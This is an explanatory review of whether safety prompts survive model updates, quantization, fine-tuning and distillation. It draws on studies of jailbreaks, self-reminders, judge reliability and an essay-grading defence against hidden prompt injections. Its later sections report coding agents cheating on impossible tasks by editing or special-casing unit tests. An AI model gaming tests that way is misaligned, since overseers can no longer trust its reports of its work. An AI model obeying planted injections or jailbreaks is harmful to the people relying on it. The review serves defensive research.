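# Whether prompt-based safety fixes survive model updates, quantization and fine-tuning

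## What a safety prompt does, and how the model beneath it can change

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text from everything it has received so far. Its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on its input, which is the text that the developer and the user supply when the model is run. If a deployer, someone who builds a product on the model, finds that it gives dangerous answers, they can try to change either one. Changing the input takes a few minutes, while changing the weights requires training data, hardware and more time.

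A safety prompt is text that a developer adds to a model's input to prevent some unsafe behaviour. It usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions from the developer or provider that the model reads before the user's message. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by whether they modify the protected model, and safety prompts are among those that do not. A deployer writes the prompt for one particular model and tests it on that model, but when the model later changes, the prompt usually stays the same.

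For example, the prompt that Meta released with its Llama 2 models tells the model to "always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe." It also lists the kinds of content to avoid and asks the model not to share false information. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the full prompt.

The self-reminder puts safety text before and after the user's message. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, designed it to counter jailbreaks, which are messages worded to get around a model's safety training, often by giving the model a persona with no rules. The opening text asks for a responsible answer with no harmful or misleading content. The closing text repeats the request so that it comes right before the model's answer. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline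 defence for diffusion language models, which generate text differently from ChatGPT, and the wording still asks the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT".

Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed the in-context defence in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). The developer places an example of a harmful request and a refusal of it ahead of the user's real message. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, the example is a request for a bomb-making tutorial followed by an apology and a short explanation. Wei and colleagues call the method "model-agnostic", and it can be used with any model that accepts a conversation, but it may not work equally well on all of them.

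### Why the same text can work differently on another model

These methods supply the safety text as ordinary input and leave the model's weights unchanged. The text shifts the model's internal state, which makes a refusal more likely. How far it shifts that state depends on the weights that training produced.

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how safety prompts affect eight open chat models of about seven billion parameters each. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with matched wording (how to capture a person against their will, how to capture precious moments with a camera) and recorded each model's internal state at the end of the input, with and without three safety prompts. The two sets of questions already formed largely separate groups without any prompt, and adding one did not noticeably pull them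 further apart, so the recordings did not support the hypothesis that the prompts help a model recognise harm. Instead, the prompts moved both groups in similar directions, towards states in which the model refuses more often. A safety prompt therefore seems to teach the model little about harm and to draw instead on a distinction and a tendency to refuse that the model already has. The models are small and from 2023, so this conclusion needs some caution, but Xie and colleagues found something consistent with it. The self-reminder removed only about a fifth of successful attacks on Vicuna, whose training had put no emphasis on human values.

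Models also learn to obey the system prompt through training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow such a ranking, with system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally text returned by tools. Writing the ranking into the prompt instead helps little when instructions conflict, according to earlier evidence reviewed in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). After GPT-5-Mini received the extra training, its unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The policy worked better because the training had changed the weights. Presumably, a change that weakens obedience to the system prompt can also weaken every safety prompt a deployer has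 written.

Even the position of the safety text can change between models, because they use different prompt templates. A prompt template is the fixed text and special tokens wrapped around a user's message before the model reads it. Llama 2's template has dedicated markers for a system prompt. For Mistral's 7B Instruct model, Lyu and colleagues followed the official documentation and put the safety text in front of the user's message, so the same safety text produced a different input for each model.

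### Four ways the model changes

A build is one exact runnable version of a model, defined by its weights, numerical format and serving settings. Each of the following changes produces a new build.

A deployer who reaches a model over the internet does not hold its weights, and from time to time the provider retires one version and offers another. Whether the deployer hears about the change depends largely on the model name in their code. A dated name normally refers to one version until the provider withdraws it, usually after published notice. An undated name switches to a newer version when the provider decides, and the deployer may have to read the release notes to find out. For example, Xie and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. A customer using the undated name could have moved from the first version to the second without changing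 their code.

**Compression.** Weight quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory. Seventy billion parameters take about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 at four bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the weights must be rounded, which slightly alters the computations that use them. Engineers also compress the KV cache, which stores the keys and values for text the model has already read and is used at each step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, so engineers shrink it by using fewer bits or discarding entries. Because the cache includes the system prompt, compressing it can degrade the model's record of the safety prompt even if the weights are unchanged. Deployers who run open models can know about these changes, since they either make them themselves or download a copy that a third party has already quantized. A hosting company's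 customers may not know, because the company can change the numerical format and keep the model's name.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Deployers usually do it themselves, to improve the model at a task such as answering medical questions, so they know the model has changed. But they may well miss the effect on safety. Lyu and colleagues trained chat models on school mathematics and found that harmful answers became more common, even with a safety prompt in place.

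**Distillation.** A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is typically smaller and cheaper to run, and it has its own weights, so a safety prompt that worked on the teacher is now applied to a different network. Providers and independent developers both make students, and a deployer may adopt one to save money. Sometimes the name shows that a model is distilled, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but a provider selling a small model has no general obligation to explain how it was made. Distillation can also train the effect of a safety prompt into a model. Lyu and colleagues describe a stage in Llama 2's training in which Meta generated safe answers with a safety prompt present and then trained the model on those answers with the prompt removed.

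### Gain, level and over-refusal

Whether a prompt "survives" one of these changes has two meanings, and they can give opposite verdicts. Let H(M) be the rate at which model M gives harmful responses to some fixed set of requests, and H(M,s) the rate with safety prompt s in place. Then:

- gain = H(M) − H(M,s)
- level = H(M,s)

The gain measures what the prompt contributes, and the level measures how much harm still gets through. In a hypothetical case, a provider replaces a model and the deployer keeps the prompt.

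| | Without the prompt | With the prompt (level) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| New model | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The prompt has become more effective as measured by its gain, but the level of harm in the product is five times higher, and the share of harm that the prompt removes has fallen from 90% to 75%. A deployer who has to answer for what users receive should care first about the level. The gain helps in deciding whether the prompt is still worth having and in finding the cause when the level changes.

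In tests by Xie and colleagues, the self-reminder lowered the success rate of attacks by about 17 percentage points on Vicuna and about 15 on GPT-4. Despite the slightly larger drop, nearly 70% of attacks on Vicuna still succeeded, compared with less than 5% on GPT-4.

A gain can also disappear because the new model is safer without the prompt. If a new model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests with or without the prompt, the gain is zero, but the level of safety is higher than before. Guo and colleagues saw something close to this when they added prompt-based defences to their more robust model and found that most of the benefit had gone.

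A third outcome, which neither number measures, is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request. A prompt that once did no damage can start to cause over-refusal on a model that is already cautious. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat model complied with none of their harmful questions, with or without a safety prompt, so Meta's own safety prompt could not reduce compliance further. It did raise refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. Meta later dropped that prompt as the default in its official code.

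Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, suggest why this is a standing risk. They ran 13 models under eight families of system prompt and analysed refusals with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Call the share of unsafe requests refused the hit rate, and the share of safe requests refused the false-alarm rate. With z converting a proportion into a distance along the normal curve:

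- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests more cleanly, and a lower c means that the model refuses all requests more readily. In all 13 models, prompts that stressed refusing produced a lower c than prompts that stressed answering. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. More explicit wording lowered c further but did not reliably improve d′. These results suggest that a safety prompt provides much of its protection by making the model refuse more of everything, and that the amount of over-refusal depends on how the model behaved without the prompt. The evidence is weaker for the strongest systems, since the study tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

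### How judges score harm, and why one label is weak evidence

Researchers usually estimate H as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. The judge is usually automated, such as a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, or another language model with a scoring rubric. Many studies report an ASR with no safety prompt in the input. That figure estimates H(M), which reflects the model's own tendency to refuse, but it isn't enough to calculate the gain or the level of any prompt.

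The choice of judge can change the measured ASR substantially. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on provoking harmful output and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges on identical responses from two Llama models under attack, a test of the models' own refusals. For the same 520 responses from Llama 3, one judge gave an ASR of 1.9% and another 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. The ASR also depends on the cutoff for harm. On one set of scores from 1 to 5, counting 3 and above as harmful gave 4.6%, and counting only 5 gave 1.3%. Lyu and colleagues count only 5, the strictest cutoff.

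Other audits found judges less reliable. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had seven judges label one dataset and obtained a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip and overstated attack success. The best judge in the comparison by Wan and colleagues did much better, reaching a kappa of 0.81 with the human labels, probably in part because of the material. Judges do well on plain refusals but badly on partial answers, and all eight judges in that comparison agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were not harmful. Nearly all the difficulty was in the remaining responses.

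A judge's steady false-alarm rate distorts the level but largely cancels out of the gain. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also marks 5% of harmless ones as harmful. If the true harmful rate is H, the measured rate is 0.05 + 0.95H. In the invented example, the old model's level would be measured as 6.9% instead of 2%, and the new model's as 14.5% instead of 10%, so a fivefold worsening would look like a twofold one. The measured gains would be 17.1 and 28.5 points, close to the true 18 and 30.

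The judge's error cancels only if its error rate is the same with and without the prompt, and comparing an old model with a new one requires the rate to be the same for both models. A constant error rate is doubtful. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labels did not count as harmful. A phrase list identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Such a judge could score a new model as more dangerous than the old one if the new model explained its refusals at greater length.

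The model's own answers vary as well. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. This too was a test of the models' own refusals. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of that variation comes from the judge, since two judges labelling the same answers agreed 89.1% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling in 92.5% of cases, ranging from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at temperature one. Random flips partly cancel in an average over hundreds of requests, but a deployer who reruns only the one request that caused trouble could get a refusal by chance and conclude that the fix still holds.

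## Three views on whether the fix lasts

Published advice divides roughly into three views on how far to trust a safety prompt on a new model build after it has passed its tests on an earlier one. The carry-over view is that a good prompt keeps working when the model changes. The patch view is that a prompt is a stopgap until training or a check outside the model can replace it. The pairing view is that nobody can tell in advance whether a prompt will work on a new build, because each test result applies only to one prompt on one build. Some large providers hold more than one of these views.

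### The prompt carries over

A safety prompt is plain text, so a deployer who switches models can copy it to the new one without retraining. Model makers have used the same prompt for more than one model. According to Lyu and colleagues, MosaicML gave two of its MPT chat models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, the same default system prompt. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* describes a setting that puts the same four sentences, beginning "Always assist with care, respect, and truth," before a conversation with the company's models. Mistral AI reports that with the setting on, its models declined every request in a set of adversarial prompts from its community. Mistral 7B and Mistral Large both still explained how to "kill" a Linux process, a harmless request that an over-cautious model might refuse.

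Large cloud providers also recommend the method. Microsoft offers ready-made safety messages that a developer can select, edit and apply to a chat model. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* includes a sample that forbids twelve kinds of content and names no particular model. Google Cloud says such instructions can "augment or replace safety filters" and reports that well-written ones did better than filters in many situations in its tests. It describes filters as the barrier against determined attackers.

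A safety prompt written for one company's model can also work on another's. Lyu and colleagues tested 400 direct harmful requests with and without Meta's Llama 2 prompt. Adding the prompt cut the share that got a harmful answer from 50% to 4.5% on Mistral's 7B Instruct model and from 27.25% to 0.75% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

There is also a reason to expect an old prompt to work better on a newer model, which is that providers train models to obey the system prompt. Guo and colleagues write the ideal as a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be every response the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that source i allows, counting down from the most trusted source. Then:

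- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response satisfies both
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The system message has the highest rank, so when a safety prompt there rules out harmful responses, no later message can allow them again. If a user asks for one, none of the responses still allowed would satisfy the request, so the model ignores it. This rule depends only on where each instruction came from, so any model that followed it perfectly would obey the same safety prompt.

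Training can make a model follow the safety rules in its system prompt more closely, though no model follows them perfectly. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports better "safety steerability", meaning greater responsiveness to those rules. The training exercises were deliberately simple, such as obeying an instruction to answer only yes or no. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks because a short program cannot grade them objectively. GPT-5-Mini still became much better at following a written safety policy, and its robustness against human attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Training unrelated to a deployer's existing prompt could therefore make that prompt more effective.

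Lyu and colleagues recommend that deployers who plan to fine-tune leave the safety prompt out of the training examples and add it when the model goes into use, a method named "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". After they trained Llama 2 on school mathematics this way, adding Meta's safety prompt cut harmful answers from 11% to about 1%. They suggest that a model can combine what it learned in one template with the safety instructions in another, though they call their understanding of the method "quite limited".

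### The prompt is a temporary patch

On one reading, many of the odder instructions in Anthropic's system prompts for Claude are hotfixes, the software term for quick repairs that serve until proper ones are ready. Several instructions that targeted known mistakes in Claude 3.7 were gone from the prompt for Claude 4, presumably because Anthropic had trained the new model to avoid those mistakes. They mostly concerned things like counting letters, but the reasoning applies equally to safety. A provider discovers a fault too late to retrain, writes an instruction, and removes it after the next round of training.

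On this view, a successful prompt patch eventually stops improving safety, because the new model is safe without it. Keeping the prompt after that risks over-refusal, as with Meta's Llama 2 prompt.

Security specialists would rather replace the prompt-based fix with a control outside the model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises against using a system prompt as a security control in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It argues that controls over who may do what must be deterministic and auditable, which language models currently are not. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt states a limit of $5,000 a day on transactions. A new model may apply the limit in the prompt differently, but changing the model cannot raise a limit that the payment system enforces.

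David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, traces the weakness to the way models work. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the piece in December 2025. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. A language model has no such separation, and training it to prefer trusted instructions adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes how the model can then internally give more weight to an unsafe user request than to the system prompt, and follow the request.

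David C therefore recommends safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the whole system can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. OWASP and David C write about attackers and don't discuss model updates, but their reasoning also applies to updates. If a prompt guarantees nothing on the current model, a deployer has no guarantee to rely on after an update.

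Supporters of the patch view do not all want the same replacement for the safety prompt. OWASP accepts that training a behaviour into a model can be effective, but warns that the model may not always adhere to it, and prefers an independent system that inspects the output. Mistral AI has moved partly towards this by deprecating its safety prompt and recommending Custom Guardrails instead. Its *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a separate moderation model that scores each request in categories such as self-harm and jailbreaking. If a score reaches the developer's threshold, the service returns an error and the main model never receives the request. The deployer can therefore replace, compress or fine-tune the main model without altering the check.

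### Each pairing needs its own test

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) argue in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that a language model and its prompt together are in a sense equivalent to a traditional model trained for one specific task. Replacing the language model then creates a different classifier, even if the prompt stays the same.

Their case study used prompts that ask a model to label comments as toxic or non-toxic, so it measured moderation accuracy, not the model's own refusals or the effect of a safety prompt. The effect of updating gpt-3.5-turbo from its March 2023 version to its June version depended on the prompt. On one set of comments, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples.

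Ma and colleagues conclude that developers need regression tests that track versions of the prompt and the model together. They also want developers to score the tests separately on groups of similar inputs, called slices, because an average can hide which inputs got worse. In a set of discussions from the software site GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the regressions.

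*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) makes a similar case for compression. Kaya tested how three small models refused on their own, without a safety prompt. Four-bit rounding made one model comply with fewer jailbreaks and made another more likely to continue a harmful reply that the tester had started. Random errors of the same size made almost no difference on average. Neither the number of bits nor a standard check on the model's predictions showed which builds would shift. Kaya therefore advises comparing every build with its original and including a reference such as an 8-bit build, which shows how many verdicts change even when the overall rate does not.

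Providers, including some that recommend safety prompts, give similar advice. OpenAI's *Model optimization* says that behaviour changes between model versions and families, so developers must measure it constantly. Microsoft's *Safety system messages* advises developers to treat the system message as a "testable artifact", build a test set of harmless and adversarial requests, and keep evaluating as models, tools and uses change. It also says that system messages are only one layer of protection and are not "one size fits all", so its advice draws on all three views.

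### Where the views part

The views disagree on whether a prompt's safety gain carries over from one version of a model to the next. The carry-over view predicts that it usually does, and that the gain is larger in models that follow instructions better. If the gain vanishes because the new model is already safe without the prompt, that supports the patch view. If one update raises the gain from some prompts and lowers it for others, the pairing view is right that there is no general answer.

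Early results are consistent with more than one view. A defence prompt in *AEGIS* (2025), tuned on GPT-4.1-mini, detected 84% of attacks on that model, 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. Stronger models could be making better use of the prompt, but the results also fit the view that every model needs its own test. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports that a guard for AI agents, tuned on one model, cut attacks on many others without changes, though its safety and usefulness still depended on the model. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), refusal examples tuned on three well-chosen models gave at least 93% of the benefit of using 23. A possible middle position is that models fall into a few groups, so testing one may reveal a good deal about the others in its group.

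If the carry-over view is right, compression should change little, because the prompt text is identical and the weights are nearly identical. It would support this view if the level stayed within a few points of the original's across the common formats. It would support the pairing view if the level moved in different directions in builds with the same number of bits, and the patch view if compression regularly raised the level while a separate filter kept catching the same requests. A proper test needs H(M) and H(M,s) for both the original and the compressed build. Kaya reports only the two measurements without a prompt.

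Further training can weaken a safety prompt's effect, but it is also one proposed replacement for the prompt. If the carry-over view is right, adding the prompt after fine-tuning should return the rate of harmful answers to near its old value, whatever the training data. A result that depends on the details of training would support the pairing view, and there is already some evidence of this. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on mathematics with Meta's prompt in every example and then tested it with the prompt, the model answered 18% of harmful requests. It answered about 1% when they left the prompt out of training and used it only in testing. The patch view depends on whether training can lower H(M) to the level the prompt used to achieve, and whether H(M) stays there after later fine-tuning.

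It also matters whether ordinary monitoring of task accuracy, error rates, speed and complaints would reveal a loss of safety. If these measures reliably got worse whenever safety did, the carry-over view would be easy to act on, because the deployer could keep the prompt and repair it when it failed. If the rate of harmful answers rose sharply while these measures held steady, monitoring would miss the failure, which would support the pairing view that every change needs a dedicated test. Supporters of outside checks can reply that a filter records what it blocks, but the usefulness of that record depends on where the filter sits. Mistral AI's guardrails examine only the input, so their counts would not change if a new main model began answering harmful requests that had always slipped past them. An output filter might detect that change.

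The patch view also requires evidence that the alternatives last longer. To get it, someone would have to make the same change to a model and compare three versions of the product: one with the safety prompt, one with the rule trained in, and one with an outside filter. If harm rose only in the version with the prompt, that would support the patch view. If the prompt held up as well as the others, supporters of the carry-over view could cite its lower cost. If the ranking varied from one change to the next, the pairing view would apply to the alternatives as well. Outside filters also need some re-testing, since Mistral AI plans to keep improving its moderation model and warns that developers who rely on its scores may have to recalibrate their rules.

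## Does a prompt written for one model work on the next?

A deployer may have to move a safety prompt because they chose a different model, perhaps a cheaper one, or because the provider replaced the old model with its successor. Most published tests compare different models. Far fewer compare successive versions of the same model, and few of those use a safety prompt.

### A detection prompt on four models

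The prompt in *AEGIS* protects a language model that grades student essays at National Taiwan University. Some students hid instructions in their essays to get full marks, a form of prompt injection, which means planting commands in text that a model will read. The defence prompt comes after the essay and has the model check whether any text above it is meant to influence the grade. An automated process wrote this prompt over eight rounds. In each, a language model revised the attacks to get past the current prompt, then revised the prompt to catch them. All of this tuning took place on GPT-4.1-mini.

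The final test used 143 essays with injections that had fooled an earlier defence, and 100 honest essays. The true positive rate is the share of essays with injections the model flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest essays it passes. The table compares the prompt before and after tuning, with the same wording on every model.

| Model | True positive rate, untuned prompt | True positive rate, tuned prompt | True negative rate, tuned prompt |
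|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

A deployer who switched from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1-nano to save money would miss 85% of injections instead of 16%. Tuning helped on every model, so part of the benefit carried over. But Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 62% of injections with the untuned prompt, so much of the 98% it caught with the tuned prompt comes from the model rather than the eight rounds of tuning.

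Flash-Lite may have scored poorly because its threshold for flagging was too high, as its flagging of almost no honest essays suggests. If its real false-alarm rate was half a percent, which a test on 100 honest essays cannot rule out, its d′ (a measure of how cleanly it separated the two groups) was about 2.3, close to GPT-4.1-mini's, which was about 2.2. When the same process tuned a prompt on Flash-Lite itself for four rounds, the true positive rate rose to 0.89 and the true negative rate fell to 0.81, which gives a similar d′ of about 2.1. So Flash-Lite could probably tell the essays apart before this tuning, but needed a prompt that made it flag more of them. Four rounds of tuning on GPT-4.1-nano raised its true positive rate only to 0.34, so the weakness there lies mostly in the model.

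A transferred prompt can also wrongly flag more honest essays. The version from the second round passed 88% of honest essays on GPT-4.1-mini but only 51% on Gemini Flash. *AEGIS* lists the Gemini model as 2.0 Flash in its true-negative figures and 2.5 Flash elsewhere.

### The self-reminder

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the self-reminder more widely, on 59 open models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They asked 70 harmful questions, either directly or through one of ten jailbreak methods, and placed the reminder in both the system prompt and the user's message. Averaged over all the models, the reminder lowered the attack success rate by at most 16%.

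That average covers very different results. In the more robust families, the reminder cut the success rate to between 54% and 86% of its original value. In the weaker families it had little effect, and in the MobileLLaMA family the rate rose slightly. With the reminder in place, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began its reply to one attack with "Sure" but then treated the request as malicious and changed course, while H2O-Danube2-1.8B-Chat acknowledged that it should answer safely but still gave the harmful content.

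Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, got a much larger effect. With a self-reminder in place, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 10% of the time instead of 50%, and attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 5% of the time instead of 45%. There are several reasons to be careful with these figures:

- Each rate comes from 20 prompts, so 10% means two successful attacks. A 95% confidence interval for two out of 20 runs from about 1% to 32%.
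- The wording was different. This reminder sat only in the system prompt, and it told the model to refuse harmful requests whatever their persona or encoding. The 20 test prompts were ten encoded requests and ten that used a persona.
- The judge counted any answer of 50 characters or more as a success unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. The list used only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. Llama-3.1-8B wrote many of those, and its 45% starting rate is therefore probably too high.
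- Nobody measured over-refusal for the reminder. A prompt that made both models refuse everything would have scored even better.

The drop on Mistral-7B is still too large to be due to chance. It also bears on the popular explanation that the reminder works only on models that already have safety training. Wang and colleagues conclude that such prompts are only as effective as the model's own "safety awareness". The self-reminder's weak effect on Vicuna and Zheng and colleagues' recordings of models' internal states also suggest this.

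Mistral-7B does not fit this account well. In a larger test with no safety prompt, Niloy and Rahaman found that it gave at least partly harmful answers to 46% of direct requests, while none of the six other models exceeded 4%. It rarely refused by default but responded strongly to a reminder. Lyu and colleagues got a similar result with Meta's prompt on 400 requests, so the small sample is not the whole explanation.

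Some further evidence for this comes from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who tested 49 models with and without a set of defences that included the self-reminder. The defences typically cut attack success by a third to a half, with larger gains on models that were initially more vulnerable. The result covers all the defences together, so it is only weak evidence about the self-reminder in particular. Vulnerable models also have more room to improve, whereas attacks on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o succeeded less than 3% of the time even without any defence. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that defences help only models that are already safe.

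A weaker version of the explanation fits the evidence better. A model probably needs to follow instructions well enough to act on the reminder, and it needs some ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it need not refuse by default. Mistral-7B plausibly meets both conditions, and the weakest small models may fail one or both. Wang and colleagues measured how well each of their models follows instructions, but they compared those scores with vulnerability to attack, not with the reminder's effect. Until someone makes that comparison, a model's refusal rate without a prompt is a poor guide to how much a prompt will help.

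### Instructions against cheating

Most of those models are small or old. For larger ones, some of the best evidence comes from tests of cheating by coding agents. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding tasks and alters their unit tests, the small checks a program must pass, so that they contradict the written specification. A model can then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that detects them. The cheating rate is therefore the pass rate and does not depend on a judge's opinion.

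They tried four wordings of the instructions. The loosest asked the model to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the test files alone. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to write special code to get past it. On short programming problems, GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models, both cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two looser wordings. With the strictest wording, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the problems and o3 on 33%. No one could have predicted this difference from the models' similar results with the looser wordings.

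Every condition included an instruction, since even the loosest wording forbade changes to the tests. The results therefore measure what stricter wording adds, which is a little less than the gain defined earlier.

GPT-5's advantage also depended on the task. On larger problems taken from real software projects, it cheated 54% of the time under strict instructions, slightly more than o3's 49%. The stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Even on the same model, a prompt that nearly eliminates a behaviour in a simple test can leave most of it in place in a harder one.

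Another fix worked much better on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 than on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The experimenters told the models that they could flag a faulty task for a human, which ended the run. On the larger problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 mostly cheated by editing the tests, and making the test files read-only worked particularly well against it. A developer who had tested only on OpenAI's models and then moved to Anthropic's would have kept the flagging option, the less useful of the two measures for Opus 4.1.

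### When only the version changes

All of these comparisons are between models that differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of an update, a researcher would test two successive versions of a model with and without the same safety prompt, using the same requests and judge. Few published studies come close to this design.

Zhong and colleagues gave the same strict instructions to three Claude models on the larger problems and found that Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Since the comparison used only the strict wording, it does not show whether the newer models followed the instructions more closely or would have cheated less anyway.

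*Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, lists how often that model and the earlier Opus 4.6 cheated on impossible tasks, both with and without a prompt. The graphical tasks required the model to operate a computer through its screen.

| Task and model | No anti-cheating prompt | With the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 7.5 points |
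| Coding, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 17.5 points |
| Graphical tasks, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% | −7.6 points |
| Graphical tasks, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% | 9.5 points |

Mythos Preview, the newer model, cheated less than Opus 4.6 without the prompt and also improved more with it. The carry-over view predicts this for models that follow instructions better. But the prompt seems to have made Opus 4.6 cheat more in the graphical tasks, though the increase may be due to chance, and a developer who had tested the prompt only on coding would not have known. Mythos Preview also belongs to a more capable class of model than Opus, so the comparison mixes an update with a change of class.

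Successive versions of a model can react differently to the same prompt even when they behave alike without it. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, found no cheating by either Claude 3.5 or Claude 3.7 in its baseline test. When told to perform at all costs, Claude 3.7 cheated in some runs, while Claude 3.5 still never did. That instruction is the opposite of a safety prompt because it pushes towards cheating. The same tests included a prompt telling models not to cheat, which produced the highest share of runs with no attempt to cheat. The remaining attempts were more decisive and succeeded more often than under some other prompts.

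### Fixed prompts for ordinary tasks

Researchers have run better controlled tests of version changes on ordinary tasks. In an early and much-discussed 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT released a few months apart and found that its behaviour had changed. The study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced those models.

Ma and colleagues ran four fixed toxicity-labelling prompts on five versions of GPT-3.5 released within 18 months, and treated each of the ten pairs of versions as a possible update. Across two sets of comments, accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and by more than five percent in about 70% of those cases. More than half of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others. On the set of general internet comments, the most detailed prompt did best for four versions in a row, but on the fifth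 it came 8.7 points behind a prompt with two worked examples.

Only 41 of the 1,000 general comments were toxic, so a program that called everything harmless would have been 95.9% accurate, which is higher than any model scored. When accuracy with the simplest prompt fell to 67.1% after the June 2023 update, at least 288 of the 329 errors must have been harmless comments marked as toxic. On the GitHub discussions, most of the new errors were toxic discussions marked as harmless, so updates to one family of models made them flag too much in one set of text and too little in another.

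Ma and colleagues also found that in 87.9% of cases where an update raised overall accuracy, at least one previously correct answer became wrong. Most of these regressions were not borderline. In 63.8% of them, the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs. A deployer who gets the same answer on every rerun of a test learns that the current model is consistent, but learns little about what its replacement will do.

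*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) is probably more useful to someone writing a safety prompt, although it did not test one. Yang, Shi and colleagues collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. They measured how often the output met each requirement, stated or not, on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model.

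After a model update, performance held steady or improved on most requirements but got worse in 22.9% of cases. It dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt did not state, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt did not ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

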